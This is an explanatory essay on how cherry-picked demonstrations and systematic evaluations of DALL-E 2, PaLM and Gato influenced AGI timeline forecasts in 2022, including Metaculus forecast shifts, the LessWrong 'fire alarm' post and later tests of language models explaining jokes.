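# Selected demonstrations and systematic tests as evidence for AI timelines

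## What is the difference between a demonstration and a systematic evaluation?

People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive use two kinds of evidence about current systems. Demonstrations are examples that developers publish, while systematic evaluations count failures along with successes. DALL-E 2, a system that draws pictures from written descriptions, provided both kinds of evidence in 2022. In April, its developer, OpenAI, published a picture that matches its caption, "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square". Later that year, for *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, the Harvard psychologists Conwell and Ullman (2022) gave the system short prompts such as "a box on a knife". They kept the first 18 pictures for each prompt, 1,350 in all, and asked 169 people which ones matched. Averaged over the prompts, participants judged about 22% of the pictures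 to match.

The picture shows that DALL-E 2 could put a bear on a skateboard at least once, but not how many images OpenAI's staff discarded first. The 22% is a rate, so a reader can use it in calculations, though it holds for odd pairings of simple objects and figures and might be quite different for bears.

### The terms

A *demonstration* is one or more outputs shown to the public as examples of what a system can do, without a count of the attempts. In a *systematic evaluation*, the testers set the test items and scoring before they see the results, and they report every result. The *error rate* is the share of attempts that fail, so computing it requires a count of all attempts.

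A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as a median year or a probability by some date. In 2022, the level most people argued about was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) described as a single piece of software that performs at human level or better across a wide range of tasks. Many people moved their AGI dates years closer that spring. No test directly measures the distance to AGI, so forecasters have to reason from existing systems, and their conclusions depend a good deal on whether they use a handful of published successes or a success rate.

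*Selection*, or cherry-picking, means choosing which prompts or outputs to show after seeing how they turned out. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), illustrates both kinds. It opens with nine striking pictures, including the bear, labelled "selected". An appendix shows random samples for three of the nine prompts. These samples show what the system typically did with the bear, and they remove the selection of outputs for those three prompts. The prompts themselves were still selected, because they came from a list that had already produced striking pictures.

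Users also select which outputs to show. In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, one early tester explained that the system returned ten pictures for each description and warned that there was "some cherry picking going on" behind the amazing ones. This can happen without dishonesty, because people share the pictures they like.

Showing only the best of ten pictures for each prompt can make a weak system look strong. If a system gets a prompt right one time in ten, and the tries are independent, about 65% of batches of ten will contain at least one good picture (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power). The demonstration will therefore include a good picture for most prompts, even though 90% of the system's tries fail.

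In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) asked for an elephant behind a tree, with the elephant's trunk visible on one side and its back legs on the other. All ten pictures had an elephant and a tree. In five, the elephant stood behind the tree, or at least further from the viewer. One had the elephant in the requested position. The success rate was therefore 100%, 50% or 10%, depending on how strictly one reads the request. The scoring rule has to be set before anyone sees the pictures, because a tester who sets it afterwards can choose the rate they prefer.

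Marcus and colleagues thought the right standard for judging a system depended on its use. A graphic artist who wants candidates to choose from can fairly judge the system by its best picture out of ten or a hundred. Someone who wants AI to run a safety-critical process needs a much higher standard, because nobody is there to discard the bad attempts. Forecasts of AGI seem closer to the second case, at least when they concern systems that do whole jobs without a person checking each step.

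Not every choice among outputs is cherry-picking, though. Ramesh and colleagues described a system that generates two candidate summaries of a picture and keeps the one that better fits the caption. A program makes this choice by a fixed rule, without a person looking, so the choice is part of the system under test. An evaluation can therefore count only the results after that step and still measure the whole system.

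### The three systems

*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced Google's language model PaLM on 4 April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Given some text, it produced a continuation, which could be an answer, a translation or computer code. Outsiders could read about it but not use it. More than eleven months later, on 14 March 2023, *PaLM API & MakerSuite* (Huffman and Woodward, 2023) offered access to "select developers", starting with one model it called efficient in size and capabilities, with other sizes to follow. The Decoder's *Google launches PaLM API and generative AI for cloud* attributed the change to the successes of OpenAI and Microsoft, after Google had long been reluctant to release its own models.

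OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April, two days after PaLM. A user types a description to get pictures, or marks part of an existing picture and describes the change. The system's first stage (the "prior") uses the caption to produce an image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what a fitting picture would contain. The second stage (the "decoder") draws a picture from that embedding. The embeddings come from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, the CLIP model used in DALL-E 2 was trained on roughly 650 million pairs.

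OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2 in steps. The first group was 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week, and mentioned that users had already made over 3 million images. On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced invitations for a million people, and in September the company dropped the waiting list. Independent researchers could therefore test DALL-E 2 within weeks, but for the other two systems they had only what the developers chose to publish.

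DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced Gato on 12 May 2022. Gato is a single neural network that takes in text, images, game screens and readings from a robot's joints, and puts out text, button presses or movements of a robot arm. DeepMind's paper *A Generalist Agent* (2022) explains that the researchers turned all of these into one long sequence of tokens, the small units that a language model reads, and trained the network to predict the next piece of text or the next action. Gato then acts one token at a time, using its most recent 1,024 tokens as context. The paper also states that DeepMind did not deploy Gato to any users.

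### Few-shot prompts and benchmarks

Tests of these systems, especially PaLM, often use a *few-shot prompt*, an input that begins with a few worked examples of the task. Google's researchers gave PaLM two jokes with explanations and then a new joke without one (a "two-shot" prompt), and PaLM continued the pattern by explaining the new joke. The examples don't change the model itself. InfoQ's *Google Trains 540 Billion Parameter AI Language Model PaLM* (2022) printed one of the new jokes with PaLM's answer. The joke was about random restarts of a neural network and ended "no good seed goes unpunished", which PaLM identified as a pun on "no good deed goes unpunished".

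The second is the *benchmark*, a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different teams can test different systems on the same items. GSM8K, for example, contains thousands of grade-school mathematics problems. Narang and Chowdhery reported that PaLM solved 58% of them when its prompt included eight worked examples with the reasoning written out. The previous best was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had been trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator and a separate answer-checker. Children aged 9 to 12, for whom the problems are meant, solve 60% on average.

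A few-shot prompt can be used with or without a benchmark. PaLM received few-shot prompts both for the math problems in GSM8K and for explaining jokes. The PaLM announcement reported how many of the GSM8K problems the model solved, but gave only examples of the joke explanations. Readers can therefore calculate an error rate for GSM8K, which is 42%, but not for the jokes.

### Chosen examples and measurements in each release

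Each of the three announcements combined selected examples with measurements on tasks fixed in advance, so none was merely a showcase. The table sorts the main items, as Narang and Chowdhery, Ramesh and colleagues, and *A Generalist Agent* present them.

| System | Chosen examples | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Explanations of new jokes; sample answers on tasks such as guessing a film from emoji | Better few-shot results than earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks; 58% of GSM8K problems solved; average score on 58 tasks from the BIG-bench suite above the average person's |
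| DALL-E 2 | Nine "selected" pictures | FID of 10.39 on a standard set of captioned photographs; preference over the older model GLIDE in 48.9% of comparisons for photorealism, 45.3% for match to caption and 70.5% for diversity |
| Gato | Hand-picked dialogues | 604 tasks with 50 runs each, over 450 of them above half of the expert score; robot tests of 200 episodes per set of objects |

In the table, FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, and lower is better. GLIDE was OpenAI's previous text-to-image model. The expert score is the performance of the specialist agent whose recorded behaviour Gato learned to imitate.

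A few examples are neither selected demonstrations nor systematic evaluations. DeepMind's researchers printed Gato's picture captions "without cherry-picking", and OpenAI's random samples of the bear are similar. Nobody chose these outputs for their quality or scored them. They are better evidence than selected demonstrations, and a reader could get a rough error rate by counting the mistakes.

The measurements also vary in what they can support. The DALL-E 2 figures in the table compare the system with real photographs or with an older model, so they are not error rates, and both models in a comparison could be good or both bad. The gallery images matched their captions impressively, but when people compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE on caption match, they favoured DALL-E 2 less than half the time. Ramesh and colleagues described its caption matching as slightly worse than GLIDE's, and its clear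 gain was in diversity.

The nine pictures came from a "production version" of DALL-E 2, which had a modified architecture, longer training and a larger dataset that OpenAI had filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. The paper's measurements are of the research versions, which are closely related to the system that drew the bear but not identical to it.

PaLM's measurements are stronger, since other people had written most of the test items and the scores covered whole task sets. The comparison with people used an average over 58 of the more than 150 tasks in BIG-bench, but InfoQ reported less precisely that the model "surpasses average human performance on the BIG-bench benchmark". A model can also have a higher average score than people across the 58 tasks while doing badly on many of them.

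Examples without scores often caught people's attention. A language processing specialist, writing in the newsletter *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP*, reviewed PaLM's benchmark results but found its joke explanations most impressive. The specialist also called these explanations anecdotal evidence and asked for better benchmarks. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022) went further, saying that AGI might come sooner than expected if PaLM also learned to write jokes. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called DALL-E 2 an important step toward AGI.

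The newsletter's reaction was understandable, since its writer had not expected any current model to explain jokes and had thought related tasks such as detecting sarcasm far out of reach. A benchmark covers only what somebody has already thought to test, so an unexpected ability will often show up first in an example. This kind of demonstration is an *existence proof*, meaning evidence that a system can do something at least once, but not of how often it can. One good explanation is significant evidence for a forecaster who had put the chance of even one near zero, but weaker evidence for a forecaster who already expected occasional successes and wanted to know whether the model was reliable.

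How far someone should have moved their AI timeline in May 2022 depends on how selectively the developers chose their examples and on the failure rates for the tasks that impressed people most. It also depends on how independent the announcements were. PaLM and Gato came out 38 days apart, with DALL-E 2 in between, and it is not obvious whether these were three pieces of evidence about the pace of AI or closer to one. Nobody could check at the time whether later tests and models would support the updates people made that spring.

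## What moved AGI forecasts in spring 2022, and how much of it was timing?

The best record of how forecasts changed that spring comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events and can revise their answers at any time. One question asks when a developer will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, meaning a single system that can pass a fixed set of language, exam and game tests. The site combines the answers into a median date. On 18 April 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that this date had drifted around the 2040s for about a year, then dropped to 2033 in a week. He called it the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and linked it to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla. Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model, and the paper about it suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently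 and could get better results from the same computing power.

Several other people recorded the date as it moved. The 2022 readings in the table come from Alexander, Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), comments on the LessWrong post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a running log in the blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), and the forecast comparison *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The two older readings come from Greg Colbourn, a commenter on Leong's post, and the newest comes from Metaculus.

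| Date of reading | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Start of April 2022 | 2043 |
| About 10 April 2022 | 2039 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| 2026, with the question still open | September 2027 |

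Alexander found the April drop odd. It halved the forecast time to AGI, from about 20 years to about 10, yet he felt that the past decade had brought four or five developments this exciting. The new systems did not seem to him more important than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, though he added that he was no expert.

The forecast dropped a second time, by about three years, between 21 April and 19 June. DeepMind released Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images and videos, at the end of April and announced Gato on 12 May. None of these readings falls in the days around the Gato announcement, so the dates alone can't show how much of the second drop was due to Gato.

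### What people were forecasting

The question has four tests, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. The system has to do well enough on a Turing test to win the Loebner Silver Prize, which means convincing judges that the human they are talking to is the machine. It has to score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge about the world. It has to reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It also has to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

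Ryan Carey, commenting on Leong's post, urged caution about this question because he considered the four tasks almost solved and thought a system could do all of them without being able to automate all human work. A ten-year fall in this forecast therefore does not imply an equal shift in the expected date of AGI as most people understand it. A LessWrong commenter noted that the dates forecast on a stricter Metaculus question were around a decade later.

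"Almost solved" fits some of the tests better than others. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can look for the system's weak spots and exploit them, while exam questions stay the same however the system answers.

If the separate tasks are nearly within reach, the date depends a good deal on whether anyone builds one system that does them all. David Johnston, a forecaster on the question, described this concern in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). He had forecast 2034 when the community forecast was 2042. His main doubt was whether combining language tasks with game playing would ever become an exciting area of research. If it didn't, AI might become able to do all four tasks long before anyone made a single system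 to do them. He moved his forecast to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, which in his view did "exactly these tasks".

"Exactly" overstates the match, since Gato held conversations and played games but the question also sets minimum scores. Still, Johnston's reasoning is sounder than the size of his forecast change suggests. He had been unsure what laboratories would choose to work on, and Gato's existence settled that whether or not DeepMind had hand-picked the published dialogues. Gato's scores mattered less to him than a leading laboratory's decision to try.

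Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on the same post, thought Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. He was defending Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes Yudkowsky mocking forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable" directions and writing, of one piece of news that had prompted such an update, "I didn't update off this." Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had never published forecasts that anybody could score.

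Kokotajlo's point is right about the technology, but it doesn't address Johnston's doubt. Anyone could see in 2021 that the components existed, but it was much harder to predict whether a laboratory would spend its time combining them.

The criticism that the forecasts moved predictably is also weaker than it sounds. In *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), Alexander pointed to Gregory Lewis's argument that rational predictions often move in predictable directions. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a system will pass some test next month. Her forecast has a 90% chance of rising to 100% and a 10% chance of falling to zero. The possible fall is nine times as large as the likely rise, so her average expected change is zero. A run of falls on Metaculus therefore doesn't prove that its forecasters were slow to update, though they may have been.

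### The "fire alarm" post

The LessWrong post appeared in the same week as the PaLM and DALL-E 2 announcements. Its anonymous author wanted the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to declare publicly that dangerous AI might be only a few years off. From "the past week's worth of papers", the author estimated a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years.

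That was already a softened version. An earlier version of the fire alarm post, quoted by a commenter, said it was "quite likely" that a fast takeoff had begun and that AGI was two to five years away. The author explained that "fast takeoff", which usually means AI rapidly improving itself, had been the wrong term. The probability, the timeframe and the predicted outcome all changed within days.

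The "papers" were four links, which the blog post *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* reproduced. They led to Google's announcement of PaLM, OpenAI's page for DALL-E 2, and tweets by the Google robotics researchers Andy Zeng and Karol Hausman. Zeng's group had just presented Socratic Models, which combines existing models by passing text between them. Hausman's had presented SayCan, which uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. The post didn't specify which of these results had been persuasive.

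When a reader asked what was so surprising, the author answered that the systems showed a large part of what was needed for something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in the real world. The author said combining the parts would "almost certainly not" work immediately, but gave it more than a 30% chance of working after about five years of parallel research. The author refused to give more detail for fear of providing irresponsible readers with a research plan.

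This is an argument from existence proofs. Each part had worked at least once in public, so a combination of them might work too. The parts' reliability matters a lot because errors accumulate along a chain. A system that needs five steps in a row, each with a 90% success rate, finishes the job only 59% of the time. The author's five years allowed for such problems, but a reader could tell little about how many there were from four announcement pages and tweets.

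Many readers were unconvinced. One, a self-described AI professor interested in language models, suspected that the results had surprised people who were trying to forecast progress less than others, and that Metaculus forecasts might already have reflected them. Another complained that the author had named no event that would prove the forecast wrong, and two readers offered a bet of up to $1,000.

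On 10 April the author added a retraction, apologising for the post and calling it "rash and ill-conceived". The author withdrew the statement that "we should pull the fire-alarm", because an alarm was unlikely to produce the careful joint effort they wanted. The author also no longer thought it clear that AGI built in this way would quickly improve itself beyond human control, but stood by the "claims on roughly-human AGI probability" and still thought the news had shortened timelines across the machine learning world.

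*When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* says that the author had "retracted the argument", but the author retracted only the call to action and kept the forecast. The retraction therefore doesn't support the claim that the April updates were a mistake.

The claim about the machine learning world is more doubtful. A commenter later reported that an AI Impacts survey of researchers had put the median date for human-level machine intelligence at 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 survey's 2061. That suggests most researchers had barely changed their forecasts, though two surveys several years apart can miss a good deal of movement in between. For example, someone who checked the Metaculus question only in August 2020 and on 18 April 2022 would have seen 2032 and 2033 and concluded that nothing had happened.

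### Did the calendar bunch the releases together?

A LessWrong commenter suggested that the week was busy because announcements of progress tend to cluster before major AI conferences. Asked which conference, the commenter said the idea came from someone working in machine learning and acknowledged that no major deadline seemed to fit. The nearest candidate was NeurIPS, one of the field's biggest conferences, which opened for submissions that week. Laboratories might have wanted to release their work before a rival submitted something similar, but an opening date puts little pressure on them because authors can submit later. The commenter suggested comparing the dates of earlier big advances with the conference calendar, which would be a much better test than one week in April.

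Even so, it's unlikely that the releases came together by pure chance. Alexander felt that there had been four or five advances this exciting in a decade, or roughly one every two years. If they arrived independently and at random, three would fall within the same seven days less than once in 40,000 years. If advances came ten times as often, it would still happen less than once in 40 years. The calculation is crude, because Alexander's count was only an impression and people decide after the fact which releases belong in the cluster. But faster progress can't easily explain such a week unless the dates were linked, perhaps by the conference, by rivalry between laboratories, or simply because Google was behind several of the results.

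If only the release dates were linked, the shared timing should make little difference to a forecast. A forecaster who saw the same three real advances over six months instead of one week should reach the same forecast, only later. Timing could then explain the speed of the drop in the Metaculus date, but not its size. It would matter more if people took that week's pace as the new normal for AI. At least one reader of the post seems to have been tempted to do so, finding it upsetting that "we are already measuring progress in weeks".

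A more serious problem is that the releases had similar causes. PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Chinchilla were all large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Someone who has just learned from PaLM that this approach works better than expected should be less surprised when DALL-E 2 works too, so the second announcement should change their forecast less than it would have alone.

Treating overlapping releases as independent evidence can make a forecast much too high. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis as under another, and it multiplies the odds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, which is odds of one to four, and each release is twice as probable if AGI is near as if it isn't. Three independent releases multiply the odds by eight, to two to one, which raises the probability to 67%. If the releases overlap, so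 that once the forecaster has seen one, each of the others is only 1.2 times as probable if AGI is near, the odds rise by a factor of 2.9 and the probability only reaches 42%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody measured how much the real releases overlapped as evidence. Chinchilla probably overlapped least. PaLM showed what a very large model could do, while Chinchilla gave a separate reason to forecast an earlier date by suggesting that models could improve without more computing power.

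### Forecasters who follow other forecasters

Alexander also worried about what he called an information cascade, in which people change their view because others have changed theirs, and still others take the growing agreement as further evidence. A hundred forecasts may then contain little more information than the first few.

A LessWrong post by Yudkowsky may also have contributed to the fall in the Metaculus forecast. At the start of April, in almost the same week as PaLM, he wrote that he was now extremely pessimistic and expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there had already moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent. Alexander saw hardly anything new about timelines in the post, but thought its emotional framing had affected people more than earlier warnings had. He counted himself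 among the "kind of panicky", and said he didn't know whether panic moves forecasting tournaments.

The way Metaculus combined forecasts made it easier for a small group to move the median. According to commenters on the fire alarm post, the site gave recent forecasts more weight and didn't weight people by their past accuracy. Forecasters also had no money at stake. The number of new forecasts needed to shift the median substantially was roughly the square root of the number of existing forecasters, or about 17 or 18 for 298 forecasters. Almost that many had come in during the week when the date moved from 2043 to 2039.

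Many of the forecasts also came from newcomers. One commenter on Leong's post counted 60 extra forecasters in a few days, an increase of about 20%, and suspected that the papers and the panic on LessWrong had drawn them in. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, found that the number had risen from 284 to 354 within a month. He pointed out that the median could have fallen because existing forecasters changed their minds or because people with shorter timelines joined.

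The second way can move the median substantially even if nobody learns anything. If 300 people have made forecasts and 60 newcomers all choose earlier dates than any of them, the median moves to the date that used to be at the 40th percentile. Giving recent forecasts extra weight moves it earlier still. The fall in the median would then overstate how much the new systems had changed people's minds, even if the newcomers were right and had good reasons for joining when they did.

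There is little direct evidence that forecasters copied each other. Johnston wrote that he tended to "defer somewhat to the community", so his forecast of 2026 was partly based on other people's dates, and it then contributed to the median that they could all see. Copying was even harder to detect outside Metaculus. On 19 April, Gaensbauer (2022) wrote in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* that several hundred effective altruists concerned with the long-term future seemed to have shifted towards much shorter timelines. He had read dozens of their opinions, which almost never included numbers. Without numbers, or at least reasons, nobody can tell whether these people reached their views separately or adopted them from each other.

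### The forecast had moved before

The forecast was not steady before April, which suggests that the showcases did not cause the whole change. The median had been 2032 in August 2020, and the April fall returned it to roughly that level. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* put the early 2020 forecast about 25 years later than a subsequent forecast of January 2026, or around 2051. If that is right, the date fell by nearly two decades within 2020, rose by 15 years by October 2021, and then fell again.

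Colbourn wondered whether the rise had come from disappointment that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, and whether PaLM had then made up for its absence. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this, but it would explain both the rise and the later fall. If so, forecasters in April were partly reversing their own earlier drift after seeing from PaLM that progress had not stalled, which is a smaller update than concluding that AGI was ten years closer than they had thought.

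The fall also seems to have begun before the showcases. The median went from 2047 in October 2021 to about 2043 at the start of April, before forecasters could have reacted to PaLM or DALL-E 2. The writer Gwern saw a similar pattern in a plot that a commenter posted under Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The curve drifted upwards through 2021 and turned down around December. This puzzled Gwern because the obvious possible causes (Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2, Flamingo and Gato) all came months later.

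That plot was of the stricter AGI question, so it doesn't show when forecasts on the weakly general question turned. Another commenter thought the plot was too noisy to pick out a particular month, and suggested chain-of-thought prompting as a possible early cause. Around then, attention had started to grow around this technique of having a model write out its reasoning, which PaLM later used on the GSM8K problems.

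The forecast date fell by 14 years between its October 2021 high and the 18 April reading, and ten of those years went in under three weeks at the start of April. PaLM and DALL-E 2 most likely triggered that faster drop, along with Chinchilla and the alarm on LessWrong. The date didn't bounce back when the excitement passed. By early July it was only about ten weeks later than its June reading, and by December it was earlier than ever. A pure overreaction would probably have faded more than that, though new systems continued to arrive and could have kept the date early.

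It's much harder to say how much of the fall was due to the selected examples. Metaculus collected dates, and few forecasters publicly explained theirs. Of the three releases Alexander named, Chinchilla had almost no showcase, since it mattered for a finding about training. PaLM's announcement had jokes and benchmark scores on the same page, and a forecaster could have changed their forecast because of either. Separating the two effects would require the forecasting histories of people who were already on the question, and their reasons at the time.

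One commenter on the fire alarm post argued that PaLM's grasp of jokes was important because jokes often involve somebody who is mistaken about the world, so explaining them implies an ability to model people with different beliefs. Without a success rate for the joke explanations, this inference depended on how Google had chosen them.

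## Were PaLM's joke explanations cherry-picked, and did later tests bear them out?

Google's procedure ruled out some ways of selecting PaLM's joke explanations, but probably not the most important one. PaLM's prompt began with the same two worked examples for every new joke. One joked that kleptomaniacs "always take things literally", and the other recommended borrowing money from pessimists because they won't expect it back.

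Google's researchers wrote the new jokes themselves, so PaLM was unlikely to have read explanations of them during training. The Next Web quoted the researchers' caveat that the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay or a reversal of expectations.

PaLM generated its explanations by greedy decoding, producing the most probable word at each step. Chatbots usually add some randomness, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so the researchers couldn't generate several explanations of a joke from the same prompt and publish the best.

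The researchers could still choose which jokes to show. If PaLM could explain only 30% of new jokes, a team that wrote 20 would get about six good explanations, which would be much weaker evidence than six good explanations from six jokes. The researchers certainly tried more than six, because Narang and Chowdhery's announcement used a joke about a whale that was not among the six that outsiders copied from the PaLM paper.

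### An ambiguous phrase

A LessWrong comment, *Are PaLM outputs cherry-picked?*, examined the paper's description of the experiment, which says that "the full exemplar prompts were written before any examples were evaluated" and that the researchers never changed them after seeing PaLM's output. It isn't clear whether "full exemplar prompts" includes the new jokes.

The phrase might also cover the new joke, because a full prompt is everything the model receives. The commenter thought this reading would rule out selection. But elsewhere the paper used "exemplar" only for the worked examples, and called the new joke an "evaluated example". If the phrase covers only the worked examples, the researchers could have tried any number of jokes and dropped or rewritten the ones PaLM got wrong. The commenter reread the description and was still unsure.

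The narrower reading seems more likely, since the sentence distinguishes the prompts from the examples that the researchers evaluated. Even the broader reading wouldn't rule out selection, because a team could write 20 jokes in advance, never change a word, and publish six. To rule it out, the paper needed to report how many jokes the researchers tried.

### The same prompts on GPT-3

Outsiders couldn't run PaLM, but they could give its prompts to GPT-3, OpenAI's older model. One LessWrong user did this with the six jokes and five reasoning puzzles from the paper. The user wrote down the plan before testing, to guard against cherry-picking, and promised to post GPT-3's first answer to each prompt regardless of quality.

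| Joke | PaLM's explanation | GPT-3's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A writer due to start at 5:00 plays with a language model for "10 minutes", and it's suddenly 9:30 | Time flies when you're having fun, and the 10 minutes were really 4.5 hours | The writer procrastinated and lost track of time |
| A couple are a good match because they get excited about food smells, doorbells and people they saw five hours ago | They behave like dogs | These are two jokes about people with different personalities |
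| A traveller hears that a stepfather's poetry reading is on 6 April and flies in on 7 April | The traveller doesn't want to go to the reading | Mothers and daughters often conflict, and this daughter is avoiding the reading |
| Someone accused of overfitting after 10,000 random restarts of a neural network concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished" | It's a pun on "no good deed goes unpunished" | A training method can get stuck and overfit the data |
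| *War and Peace* isn't scary to someone who had to review an intern's whole "CL" on his last day | Reviewing all that code was even more daunting than the long book | "CL" probably means "cover letter", so the project was quite small |
| The difference between a zebra and an umbrella is that one is a striped animal and the other keeps off rain | It's an anti-joke, because the listener expects a funny answer | It's a play on words about two things that protect you |

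By a lenient standard, PaLM explained all six jokes and GPT-3 explained the first and third. A stricter grader might take marks off PaLM for its explanation of the pun about somebody who ran a neural network 10,000 times and presumably kept the best run. PaLM identified the wordplay but never mentioned the restarts or the overfitting.

The *War and Peace* joke confused people too. "CL" is Google jargon for "change list", a set of code changes that a colleague has to review. Readers of the comparison proposed several theories of why the joke might be funny, and one thought their confusion "does not bode well" for it as a test of AI.

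GPT-3 did worse on the puzzles. For example, it put Mount Rushmore in Wyoming and so named the wrong state capital. PaLM's final answers were mostly good, but one rested on a faulty inference. In that puzzle, Jennifer sees a cloud below her, unbuckles her seatbelt and heads to the bathroom, and the model has to say whether she is probably travelling at more than 300 miles per hour. PaLM correctly answered yes, but it reasoned that 300 miles per hour is "about the speed of a commercial airplane". Airliners usually cruise at 500 to 600, and if PaLM's figure were right, Jennifer could easily be travelling at less than 300. When another outsider tried the puzzle on GPT-3, it gave the right cruising speed but answered no.

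Google published PaLM's airplane answer despite the mistake. That is mild evidence that the researchers weren't discarding every flawed output, though they may have checked only the final answers.

One reader concluded that GPT-3 explained the jokes better than expected but still worse than PaLM, and that it got almost all the puzzles wrong. The reader also warned that nobody knew how selectively Google had chosen PaLM's examples, but GPT-3's answers weren't selected at all.

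This difference could produce a gap between two equally good models. Suppose PaLM and GPT-3 can each explain half of all new jokes, and Google publishes only jokes that PaLM got right. PaLM will then score six out of six, and GPT-3 will score about three, which is not far from GPT-3's actual score of about two. The comparison does show that the jokes weren't so easy that any large model could explain them, but it can't show how much better PaLM was, if it was better at all.

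The test had some smaller flaws. The LessWrong user set GPT-3's "best of" option to 10, which makes the software generate ten answers and return the one that the model rates most probable. This differs from the greedy decoding that Google used, though it isn't cherry-picking, because the selection is automatic. GPT-3 returned nothing for the zebra joke until the user added "Explanation:" to the prompt. Chance also affected individual answers. When the other outsider tried the *War and Peace* joke with a slightly different prompt, GPT-3 answered that "CL" meant "command line".

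### How often did later models succeed?

Researchers who later counted successes and failures at explaining jokes tested other models, so their results can't tell us PaLM's error rate. The results do show whether large language models could really explain jokes, and how reliably.

Each week, The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) turned 704 of these cartoons into tests. They described Google's work on PaLM's jokes as a "qualitative exploration", which is fair. In their matching test, a model had to pick the right caption from five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The wrong captions were finalists from other weeks. The language models couldn't see the cartoons, so they worked from descriptions written by people.

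The version of GPT-3 that the LessWrong user had tested got 57% right when its prompt included five worked examples. GPT-4 got 84.5% right in May 2023. Three people who looked at the cartoons themselves got 94% right.

Explaining the captions was harder. Three judges compared GPT-4's explanation with a person's for each of 130 captions, without knowing which was which, and the majority preferred the person's 68% of the time. An explanation can be correct but worse than another, so this isn't an error rate. All three judges preferred the person's explanation in 39 cases and GPT-4's in eight. However, when Hessel and colleagues examined the 39 cases, they found that GPT-4 had usually misinterpreted the scene.

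Progress was still fast. Judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's in 93% of pairs. The researchers had hoped to use GPT-3 to help build their collection of explanations, but too few of its attempts were correct. The version of GPT-3 that did better than a reader expected on Google's jokes was therefore close to useless on these captions. PaLM might also have failed on them, despite its six successes.

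By 2025, the best models missed much less. For *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) took about 300 captioned cartoons and listed one to three facts that any correct explanation of each had to include, such as the double meaning of "weasel" in a cartoon about a politician. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the 499 facts, and several other leading models covered about 80%. On a harder subset, which needed several steps of reasoning or obscure cultural knowledge, no model got above 60%.

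GPT-4o graded these explanations, and Narad and colleagues checked its grades against 300 expert judgments. GPT-4o passed about 15% of the answers that the experts had failed, and failed about 7% of those they had passed. The researchers concluded that the grader was lenient and the scores were therefore upper bounds. That doesn't follow for the best models, because most of their answers are right, which gives the grader many more chances to fail a right answer than to pass a wrong one. The published rates imply that GPT-4o wrongly failed about 16 answers in the check and wrongly passed about eight. If the same rates held for o3, its true score would be about 92%.

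Written descriptions also made these tests easier because models didn't have to interpret the pictures. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) found that when models had to match captions to the cartoons themselves, most of their errors came from misreading the picture. When they had to choose the better of two captions, their errors more often involved the humour. A low score on a cartoon test may therefore reflect a model's vision more than its grasp of jokes.

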